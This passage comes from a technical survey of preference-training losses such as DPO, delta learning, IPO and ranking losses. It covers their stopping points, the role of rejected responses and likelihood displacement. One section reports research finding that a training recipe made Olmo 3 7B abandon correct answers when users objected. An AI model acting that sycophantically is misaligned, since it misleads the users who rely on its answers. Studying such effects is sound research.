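If the teachers agree, the student doesn't move. Averaged over all inputs, it moves in the direction of

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of this movement toward $\theta^*$ is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, where each $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between a teacher and $\theta^*$. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second. Pairing a teacher that is right 67% of the time with one that is right 50% of the time can therefore improve a student that is already right 80% of the time.

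The movement also includes the teachers' errors, which can cancel the benefit if they line up with the student's. The errors rarely line up when there are many dimensions, but training must still stop before the teachers' errors build up.

The rejected labels in this proof come from a second model that makes its own errors, so the method doesn't need degraded copies. But in the proof, every input has exactly one true label, which excludes cases like the two dates for Malaysia's independence, where the second model's answer would also be right.

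### Reasoning and later open models

The same approach works for step-by-step reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model on mathematics. Training it to prefer a weak 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking the answers, helped about as much as training it to prefer verified correct solutions to incorrect ones from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

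Lee and colleagues also took both responses from a single 4B model and varied only which final answers were correct. The 8B model started at about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another raised it to 71.9%. Its score rose even when it was trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. They conclude that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The differences are small, though, and on science questions the model did slightly better when the rejected solution was incorrect.

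*Olmo 3* used delta learning for its reasoning models because further fine-tuning on solutions from Qwen3 32B made the model worse, while training it to prefer such solutions over those from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B still improved it. Delta learning was also more practical, since judge-ranked data needs a varied pool of models and few open models showed their reasoning.

In the 32B version, this stage raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2% to 70.7% and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8% to 81.9%. It lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 83.9% to 80.6%.

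The ordinary chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, uses a mixture of pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data for the 7B model contain 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

### What else the weaker model's answers contain

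Blank and colleagues found that this recipe increased sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B, which here means giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" Olmo 3 7B gave up its answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen3 models gave a rate of 35%. With the labels reversed, so that the 0.6B model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

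Hardly any of the data resembles a model giving up correct answers. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and the rejected responses agreed with the user slightly more often than the chosen ones (6.4% against 5.9%). But Qwen3 32B gives up correct answers 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and across 15 pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates strongly predicted the trained model's rate. Imitating the chosen responses alone produced less than half of the increase in that rate, so the contrast with the rejected ones mattered.

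These results are difficult to explain if the smaller model's answers are only degraded copies of the larger model's. The smaller model rarely abandons a correct answer under pressure, and training against its answers seems to have also weakened this tendency in the trained model. That is unsurprising if each rejected response is instead a sample of the smaller model's whole way of behaving. The evidence so far covers trained models of 7B and 8B parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

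Differences in style are easier to find in the text. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature such as bullet points, which the chosen model uses with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model with probability $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature can guess which response was chosen with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

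If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer by checking for bullet points is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower that accuracy, so the policy can learn to use bullet points instead of giving better answers.

The clues can be very strong. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of the judge-ranked pairs that Curci and colleagues used for comparison. For another pair of models, formatting alone separated chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems almost perfectly.

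They also got much weaker results from two-model pairs than Geng and colleagues had. Judge-ranked pairs from many models raised the average score of a 1B OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points, while pairs from two models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, so it isn't clear why two-model pairs matched judge-ranked data in the first study but fell so far behind in the second.

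Variety in the responses seems to help. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models instead of a single pair, still without a judge for each pair of responses, three of the four models they trained improved more. All of them still did worse than with the judge-ranked data.

### Rejected answers that are factually right

A difference in style can be especially harmful when the rejected response is correct. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studied a method for teaching a model new facts. The model is first trained on many texts about the facts. Preference training then helps it recall them, using a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The method assumes that the model's own answer is usually wrong.

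After the first stage, the model often answered correctly already. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually right on QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and 85.2% were right on AToKE, which asks about facts that change over time. These correct answers differed from the reference answers only in length, wording and format.

DPO still lowered their probability. On AToKE, accuracy fell from 0.885 before preference training to 0.738 afterwards. Most of the loss was on new facts, where accuracy dropped from 0.892 to 0.620.

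Style-Debiased DPO first has a language model check whether each rejected answer agrees with the facts. If the answer is wrong, the pair stays as it is. If it is right, the labels are swapped, so that training favors the model's own answer over the reference answer. Let $p$ be the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, and suppose that every pair has the same difference in style. The swapped pairs then get a weight $w$ that makes the effects of style cancel:

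$$p - w(1-p) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

On AToKE, $p$ is 0.148, so each swapped pair counts about 0.17 times as much as an ordinary one. Dropping the correct answers from the data would have a different effect, because the model would still learn from the remaining pairs to copy the style of the reference answers.

With this change, accuracy on AToKE rose to 0.982. On QuALITY it rose from 56.21% to 59.17% at the best checkpoint. Dropping the pairs instead of swapping them gave 55.82%. The QuALITY gain is modest compared with the variation between training runs. The best checkpoints of three runs averaged 58.55%, with a standard deviation of 1.75. The AToKE figures come from a single run, although two other models showed the same pattern.

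The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. Swapping also lowers the probability of correct reference answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara had to leave the marker that ends a response out of the loss, because otherwise the model learned not to stop and repeated itself endlessly.

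## What DPO and ranking losses do to the rejected response

How far DPO eventually lowers a rejected response's probability depends on beta and on how often that response wins comparisons. For a single pair, a short calculation gives the end point.

### One pair with divided votes

Suppose many people compare the same two responses, A and B, and a share $p$ of them prefer A. The dataset then contains many copies of the pair. A is the chosen response in a share $p$ of them, and B is the chosen response in the rest. Write $u$ for A's lead over B in implicit reward:

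$$u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

The average DPO loss over all the copies is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-u)$$

and its slope with respect to $u$ is $\sigma(u) - p$. Training widens A's lead as long as $\sigma(u)$, the share of votes the policy implicitly predicts for A, is below $p$. It stops when the two are equal, which gives

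$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, prove this for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

If 60% of people prefer A and the reference model is indifferent, the policy's odds of A against B are $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At a beta of 1, the policy writes A and B in the ratio 60 to 40, matching the votes. At 0.5, the value in the LLM-jp-4 recipe, the ratio is about 69 to 31. At 0.1, the odds are about 57.7 to 1, so B gets 1.7% of the probability the two responses share. Even a vote of 51 to 49 becomes roughly 60 to 40 at that setting. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) put the usual range of beta at 0.03 to 0.1.

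The exaggeration occurs because DPO trains the policy to maximize reward rather than reproduce the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% vote for A over B means that A's reward is higher by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. With a small beta, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is small, so even this slight advantage can shift the policy strongly toward A. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes a different goal, which is to match the distribution behind the annotator's choices. The best policy does this if the score in the loss is the log-probability of the response. This is the same as DPO with a beta of 1 and a reference model that gives every response equal probability.

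Nearly removing the rejected response is harmless when nobody wants it. Suppose 99% of annotators choose 52 as 130% of 40, and 1% choose 54 because they misread the question. At a beta of 0.1, the odds against 54 are about $10^{20}$ to 1, and the annotators who chose it by mistake would not object. Now suppose 60% of annotators prefer 1957 as the date of Malaysia's independence and 40% prefer 1963. At the same beta, the policy gives 1963 in only about one in 59 answers. The loss receives only the preference probability $p$, so it treats a 40% share of mistakes the same as a 40% share of considered opinions.

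The minority's votes also give the loss a minimum, where training would stop. If a developer takes a majority vote first, A is the chosen response in every copy, $p$ is 1, and the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, without ever reaching a minimum. The same applies if the pair appears only once, as most pairs do, although opposite labels on similar prompts can still keep the policy from moving that far. Real training usually ends well before that limit, and Kim and colleagues note that limited model capacity and imperfect optimization often keep a policy from reaching its theoretical optimum.

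The formula fixes only the ratio between A and B, so the two together could end up with 90% of the policy's probability or with 5%, and both can become less likely while A's lead grows. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes DPO because its loss doesn't determine the best policy when there are too few comparisons.

The result also depends on the reference model. If that model makes B nine times as likely as A, then with a beta of 1 the 60% vote for A still leaves B six times as likely as A, while with a beta of 0.1 A becomes about six times as likely as B. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) builds its analysis on this dependence.

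### From one pair to a whole dataset

Pan and colleagues extend the calculation to all the responses to a prompt. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of the chosen responses in the dataset and $\pi_r$ that of the rejected ones. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

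A response gains weight if it is chosen more often than it is rejected. A response chosen and rejected equally often keeps its weight from the reference model, however many comparisons it has lost. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The theorem requires the chosen and rejected responses to be drawn independently. Then the pair with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected has frequency $\pi_c(y)\,\pi_r(y')$, and the reverse pair has frequency $\pi_c(y')\,\pi_r(y)$. Substituting these frequencies for $p$ and $1-p$ in the formula for a single pair gives the theorem.

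The single pair itself breaks this condition, because if A is chosen, B must be rejected. With a 60 to 40 vote, A makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, and B the opposite. The theorem would then give odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6}\right)^{1/\beta} = 2.25^{1/\beta}$$

Independent draws would have produced A over B 36% of the time, B over A 16% of the time, and A or B paired with itself in the remaining cases. Without the self-pairs, that amounts to a 69% vote for A instead of 60%. At a beta of 0.1, the ratio is then about 3,325 to 1 instead of 57.7 to 1.

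The theorem fits delta learning better, since one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones without seeing the chosen ones. It fits less well when a judge picks the best and worst of the same four samples, because each choice depends on the other samples.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. In their clearest case, beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, so the formula reduces to $\pi_{\text{DPO}} = \pi_c$ and DPO imitates the chosen responses. A smaller beta amplifies the differences between the chosen responses and the reference model. A response twice as common among the chosen responses as in the reference model gains a factor of 2 at a beta of 1, but a factor of 1,024 at a beta of 0.1.

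They also argue that the rejected distribution often matters little. Two sets of rejected responses may differ only where chosen responses are rare, and the ratio of chosen to rejected probability can be close to zero there for both. This argument holds only if both sets cover those regions. If the wrong answer 170 makes up 1% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones, training nearly removes it. If it makes up 1% of each, it keeps its weight from the reference model. The choice of rejected responses therefore determines which mistakes DPO suppresses.

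They also prove that training leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it appears in no comparison. The proof assumes that each response's probability can change on its own. In a neural network, all responses share the same weights, so training on a few can change the probabilities of many others. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three sections to two, and it learned to write 81, although no response in its data had that many.

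### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

Pan and colleagues tested their conclusions on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the starting model Geng and colleagues also used. For each prompt, they had a reward model rank five responses from best to worst. In some datasets they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, while in others they kept the worst as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table below shows the results with 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The last column is the mean of their other four tests, which cover general knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and school mathematics.

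| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from "high" to "worst" added only 2.9. The gap was much smaller on the other four tests, where the two changes added about 3 and 2 points. With 4,603 prompts from a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, changing the rejected response made almost no difference on those four tests.

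A better chosen response also widens the quality gap when the rejected one stays the same. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues built some datasets with nearly equal gaps but different chosen responses, and others with the same chosen responses but different gaps. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4.

They also tried sampling the rejected responses from the policy itself as it trained. They prove that, for a small beta, this is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Every pair then has a weight near one half, and the pushes against the policy's own samples average out to zero because its probabilities must add up to 1. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and plain fine-tuning scored 35.8, close to the best result in the table. But fine-tuning averaged only 68.1 on the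 other four tests, compared with 71.2 for DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones, so the model seems to have learned something from the contrast between responses that it did not learn from imitation.

Different experimental conditions account for much of the apparent conflict between these results and delta learning, in which the quality gap mattered most and better chosen responses soon stopped helping. Geng and colleagues found that a wider gap helps only up to a point, and Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly beyond it, though this is hard to check because the two studies measured quality on different scales. Geng and colleagues also found that the model gains less when the chosen responses are much weaker than its own. Some of Pan and colleagues' chosen responses were probably that weak, because training with "low" responses chosen over "worst" ones in Open Assistant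 2 lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5.

The findings still conflict on how much good chosen responses matter. In the table, going from "high" to "best" added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but less than 1 point on the other tests. The choice of tests can't fully explain the conflict. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 tests, which would hide most of an effect confined to AlpacaEval 2. But on AlpacaEval 2 alone, their pairs from two small models scored 36.1, while the original Tülu 3 data, with much better chosen responses, scored 32.8.

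Lee and colleagues also found that the answer depends on the test. They took the rejected solutions from a single 3B model and the chosen ones from increasingly strong models, up to 49B. The training data was mathematics, but mathematics scores barely improved as the chosen solutions got better, while science and programming scores rose steadily. As in the lower half of the table, the gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened as the chosen ones improved.

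The strongest evidence that rejected responses matter comes from Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They first fine-tuned models of 7B to 72B parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then applied DPO with further GPT-4o solutions as the chosen responses. They varied only the source of the rejected responses, and every rejected program failed at least one unit test. Rejected programs from smaller models always led to better results than those from the original or fine-tuned version of the model in training. For a 14B model, replacing failed programs from its original version with those from a 1B model raised the success rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

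This is compatible with the small effects that Pan and colleagues found, because they varied the quality of the rejected responses, while Cai and colleagues varied who wrote them. In the latter study, all the rejected programs were wrong, but those from some sources were more useful than others.

Cai and colleagues then varied the content of the rejected responses. Replacing them with gibberish of the same length gave about the same result as fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, except for a larger gain in the 7B model. Real programs written for other prompts did better than gibberish, by 1.28 points for the 7B model. Those programs still beat gibberish after their tokens were shuffled, by 0.73 points for the 14B model. A shuffled program written for another problem is neither a degraded copy of the chosen response nor a coherent alternative to it, so neither description accounts for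 all of the benefit.

### What the ideal rejected response would be

Developers get conflicting advice on how bad a rejected response should be. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for high-quality rejected responses. A pair with a large quality gap has little effect on training once the chosen response has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one. But a large quality gap doesn't guarantee a large reward gap, and no pair has one when training begins.

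Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, approach the question from the other end. They fix the policy $\pi^*$ that training should produce and ask which rejected responses would produce it. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the answer is

$$\pi_r(y) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\,\beta}}$$

Replacing $\pi_c$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in Pan and colleagues' theorem and solving for $\pi_r$ gives the same formula. The assumption about the chosen responses is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on them.

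Suppose the reference model dates Malaysia's independence to 1957 in 70% of its answers and to 1963 in 30%, and a developer wants an even split. At a beta of 1, the ideal rejected responses are 84.5% "1957" and 15.5% "1963". Both dates belong among the rejected responses, and "1957" appears more often only because the model overuses it. At a beta of 0.1, the ideal shares are 71.7% and 28.3%, close to the 70% and 30% among the chosen responses. This small difference is enough because training magnifies it.

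The ideal rejected response is therefore sampled from a second policy, which fits the view of rejected responses as genuine alternatives. This policy differs from the reference model in the opposite direction from the target policy. It gives extra probability to whatever the model should do less often, but it still sometimes produces good answers.

Won and colleagues confirmed on a small artificial problem that DPO recovers the target from such data, and that several competing losses recover it less accurately. The formula is hard to use directly with a real language model, because a developer who could calculate $\pi^*$ would already have the desired policy. Their experiments on real datasets support DPO's use of a reference model but don't test rejected responses drawn from the ideal distribution.

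Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, give the rejected response a more modest role. They start from a model that makes a response more probable the higher its implicit reward. Fitting that model to the chosen responses requires a normalizing constant, a sum over every possible response that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum is far too long to calculate, so they estimate it from a few samples, a technique called contrastive divergence. With the chosen response $y_0$ and $M$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the loss is

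$$-\hat{r}(x,y_0) + \log\sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{\hat{r}(x,y_i)}$$

With a single sample, this is exactly the DPO loss, and the sample is the rejected response. The rejected response represents everything else the model might write, so the derivation doesn't require it to be bad.

A good estimate needs samples that contribute a lot to the sum. Chen and colleagues' method, MC-PO, therefore picks each rejected response from a set of candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\hat{r}}$. If three candidates have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1, it picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The choice shifts during training toward responses that the policy has come to favor.

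On Llama-3.1-8B, trained with ranked responses from several models, MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO with randomly picked rejected responses won 33.7%. On Arena-Hard, the win rates were 63.8% and 60.3%. Always rejecting the candidate with the lowest implicit reward gave worse and less stable results. In another test, the researchers added to the candidates a copy of the chosen response with two tokens swapped. When DPO always rejected this copy, the trained model won only about 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, while the model trained with MC-PO still won 29%.

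Cai and colleagues seem to recommend the reverse. They sampled eight candidate programs per prompt from each source and compared rejected responses that were likely under the reference model with ones that were unlikely. The unlikely ones worked better for every source, with a success rate of 63.1% against 61.9% in the clearest case. But MC-PO selects by implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model, so a response can be unlikely under the reference model and still have a high implicit reward. The tasks also differed, since the rejected programs were all wrong, whereas a runner-up in a list of chat answers may be excellent. Neither result shows that likely rejected responses are better or worse in general.

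### Where other losses stop

DPO keeps raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one unless contradictory labels stop it. Other losses stop at different points, and each stopping point implies something about how much probability a second-best response should keep. Liu and colleagues give the formulas for several of them.

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) asks for a fixed lead, $\delta$:

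$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi(y_c \mid x) + \log\pi(y_r \mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi(y^* \mid x)$$

The first term is zero once the log-probability of the chosen response leads by $\delta$, and it then has no further effect on the rejected response. The second term keeps the policy close to good examples $y^*$, which come from the fine-tuning data or are the fine-tuned model's own top-ranked responses. When votes on a pair are divided, the first term is lowest when the lead is exactly $\delta$. Up to that point, widening the lead lowers the loss on the majority's copies of the pair more than it raises the loss on the minority's. Beyond it, the majority's loss stays at zero while the minority's keeps rising. SLiC-HF therefore favors the same lead whether the majority is narrow or overwhelming.

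IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a target for the lead and penalizes any departure from it:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

IPO training reduces the chosen response's lead over the rejected one when that lead grows too large. Dumoulin and colleagues explain that IPO is meant for annotators who always give the same answer, because that is when DPO fails to keep the model close to the reference model. When annotators disagree, the lead settles at $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the chosen response. This value is proportional to the margin of the vote and cannot exceed $1/(2\beta)$.

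The table shows A's share of the combined probability of A and B at each loss's minimum. The calculations use a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, a beta of 0.1 for DPO and IPO, and a $\delta$ of 2 for SLiC-HF without its second term.

| People who prefer A | DPO | SLiC-HF | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 88.1% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
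| 100% | approaches 100% | 88.1% or more | 99.3% |

Of the three, IPO takes the least probability away from a response that a large minority prefers. It also leaves a little probability on a response that nobody wants, which is a drawback if that response is dangerous.

Two further losses use a ranked list of responses, $y_1$ to $y_N$ from best to worst. Write $\ell_i$ for the average log-probability per token of response $y_i$. RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) minimizes

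$$\sum_{i<j}\max(0,\; \ell_j - \ell_i) - \lambda\log\pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

The first part of the RRHF loss requires only the right order, with no margin. It stops lowering the probability of the second-best response as soon as the best one is ahead, so the two can remain almost equally likely per token. The last term keeps raising the probability of the best response. RRHF takes its ranking from a reward model, so a 60 to 40 split among people is lost before training begins.

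The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response out of all of them, then the best of those left, and so on. With a score $s_i$ for each response, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

PRO (preference ranking optimization) uses a Plackett–Luce loss whose scores are the averages $\ell_i$, adjusted so that larger differences in reward require larger differences in probability. As with DPO, the gradient of a Plackett–Luce loss never quite reaches zero if every copy of a list has the same order. If the orders vary, the gradient reaches zero when the predicted choice probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as the model allows.

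A ranking loss over a full list can raise the second-best response, which DPO would lower if it were the rejected response in a pair. Suppose four responses start with equal scores. Choosing the best of the four lowers the second-best response, but choosing it over the remaining two raises it by more. Over the whole ranking, the pushes on the four scores, from best to worst, total +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. Chen and colleagues' loss with several rejected responses keeps only the first choice, so it would lower the other three responses equally. If a developer stores just the top two as a pair, as the *Thomson* recipe sometimes does, DPO also lowers the second-best response, because the data no longer include its two wins.

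## When the chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same

When a rejected response is almost a copy of the chosen one, it is easier to tell why it lost. If two answers differ only in one number, that number must be the reason. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built their revised pairs on this idea. But a near-copy also shares most of what makes the chosen response good. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, so the chosen response often becomes less likely too.

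In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training reduces the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. The lost probability has to go to other responses. In their terms, the displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

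### Two responses that differ in one token

Suppose the prompt asks for 130% of 40 apples. The chosen response is "That makes 52 apples in total" and the rejected one is "That makes 54 apples in total". A model computes the probability of a response token by token, each given the text before it. If every word and number is one token, a DPO step affects the parts of the chosen response differently:

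1. "That makes" comes before the difference. Both responses have the same tokens after the same text, so the upward and downward pushes cancel.
2. "52" and "54" compete for the same position. The step makes 52 more likely and 54 less likely.
3. "apples in total" comes after the difference. The step raises these words after "52" and lowers them after "54".

The trouble comes from the words after the number. "That makes 52" and "That makes 54" are so similar that the model processes them in nearly the same way, so a push on the next token after one carries over to the other. A push is weaker when the token is already likely. If "apples" has a probability of 90% after "52" and 70% after "54", the upward push from the chosen response is 0.1 and the downward push from the rejected response is 0.3. The net downward push of 0.2 makes "apples" less likely in the chosen response too.

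*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified model in which the pushes carry over completely, assuming that the shared words are at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one. If "apples" has only one alternative, its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.04 times the step size. If 52 and 54 start equally likely, the log-probability of 52 rises by the step size. The chosen response as a whole therefore becomes less likely once more than 25 such words follow the number.

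They also trained GPT-2 small to label statements by sentiment, with the true label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. Training raised the probability of the chosen response when the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". It lowered that probability when both responses continued with "sentiment", and lowered it further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

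### Gradient coupling

The same calculation works for any pair. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, which are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to raise each response fastest. After one DPO step, the changes are approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_r \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

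where $C$ is positive and combines the step size, beta and the weight of the pair. The chosen response's lead grows by $C\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response itself becomes less likely whenever $g_c \cdot g_r$ exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$.

Suppose $g_c$ has length 1 and $g_r$ has length 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the chosen response changes by +0.4 and the rejected one by −3.4, in units of $C$. If the cosine is 0.8, the changes are −0.6 and −2.4, so both fall. Both can rise if $g_c$ is the longer gradient. If the lengths are equal, the chosen response cannot fall in this approximation, however similar the gradients are. Similarity is therefore harmful only when the rejected response has the longer gradient, which Yuan and colleagues often observed. In the apple example, the rejected gradient is longer at "apples" because that word was harder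 for the model to predict after "54".

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extend this to losses that weight the two responses differently. Write $\rho$ for the cosine, and assume it is positive. For the rejected response to fall without dragging down the chosen one, the weight on the chosen response divided by the weight on the rejected one must lie between

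$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_c\|}$$

If the two gradients have lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, this range runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO always weights them equally, so its ratio of 1 is too low. At a cosine of 0.99 the range shrinks to 1.98 to 2.02, so very few weightings work when the gradients point in nearly the same direction.

Their remedy, reward calibration, keeps adjusting the ratio toward the middle of this range, which is 2 in the example. It helped most where training had gone badly wrong. It raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 for Mistral-7B trained with DPO, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, where plain DPO had already worked.

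### From "No" to "Yes"

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the chosen response becomes more likely when both responses are single tokens. Their proof assumes that the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the text so far, stay fixed. Real training changes these embeddings. When Razin and colleagues trained models whose embeddings could change, even single-token chosen responses became much less likely.

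Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They ran supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, then trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows averages over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen answer at first | Lowest during training | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
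| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | yes |

The displacement in the last row was benign, since "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, and some of the lost probability went to answers with a different or opposite meaning.

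The explanation lies in how a model scores its next token. Each token has its own vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first coordinate stands for negative meaning and the second for plain wording:

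- "No" is (2, 1).
- "Never" is (3, −1).
- "Yes" is (−2, 1).

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 2). A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 5, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 4. "Yes" gains the most because the step moves away from the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response to get $H_c$, and do the same for the rejected response to get $H_r$. The score is

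$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

The score is the overlap between the two responses minus the chosen response's overlap with itself. It has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to become less likely under gradient coupling, but uses embeddings instead of gradients. If $H_c$ is (2, 0), then an $H_r$ of (3, 1) gives a score of 2, while an $H_r$ of (1, 2) gives −2. Higher scores predict more displacement. The developer can calculate the score by running the model once over the data, without training.

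Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, while those in the groups with low scores became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

Two responses can thus have similar hidden embeddings even when their wording differs. Length also affects the score. The inner product between hidden embeddings of different responses is nearly always positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the overlap. As a result, the rejected response is often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs.

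### Training on two refusals

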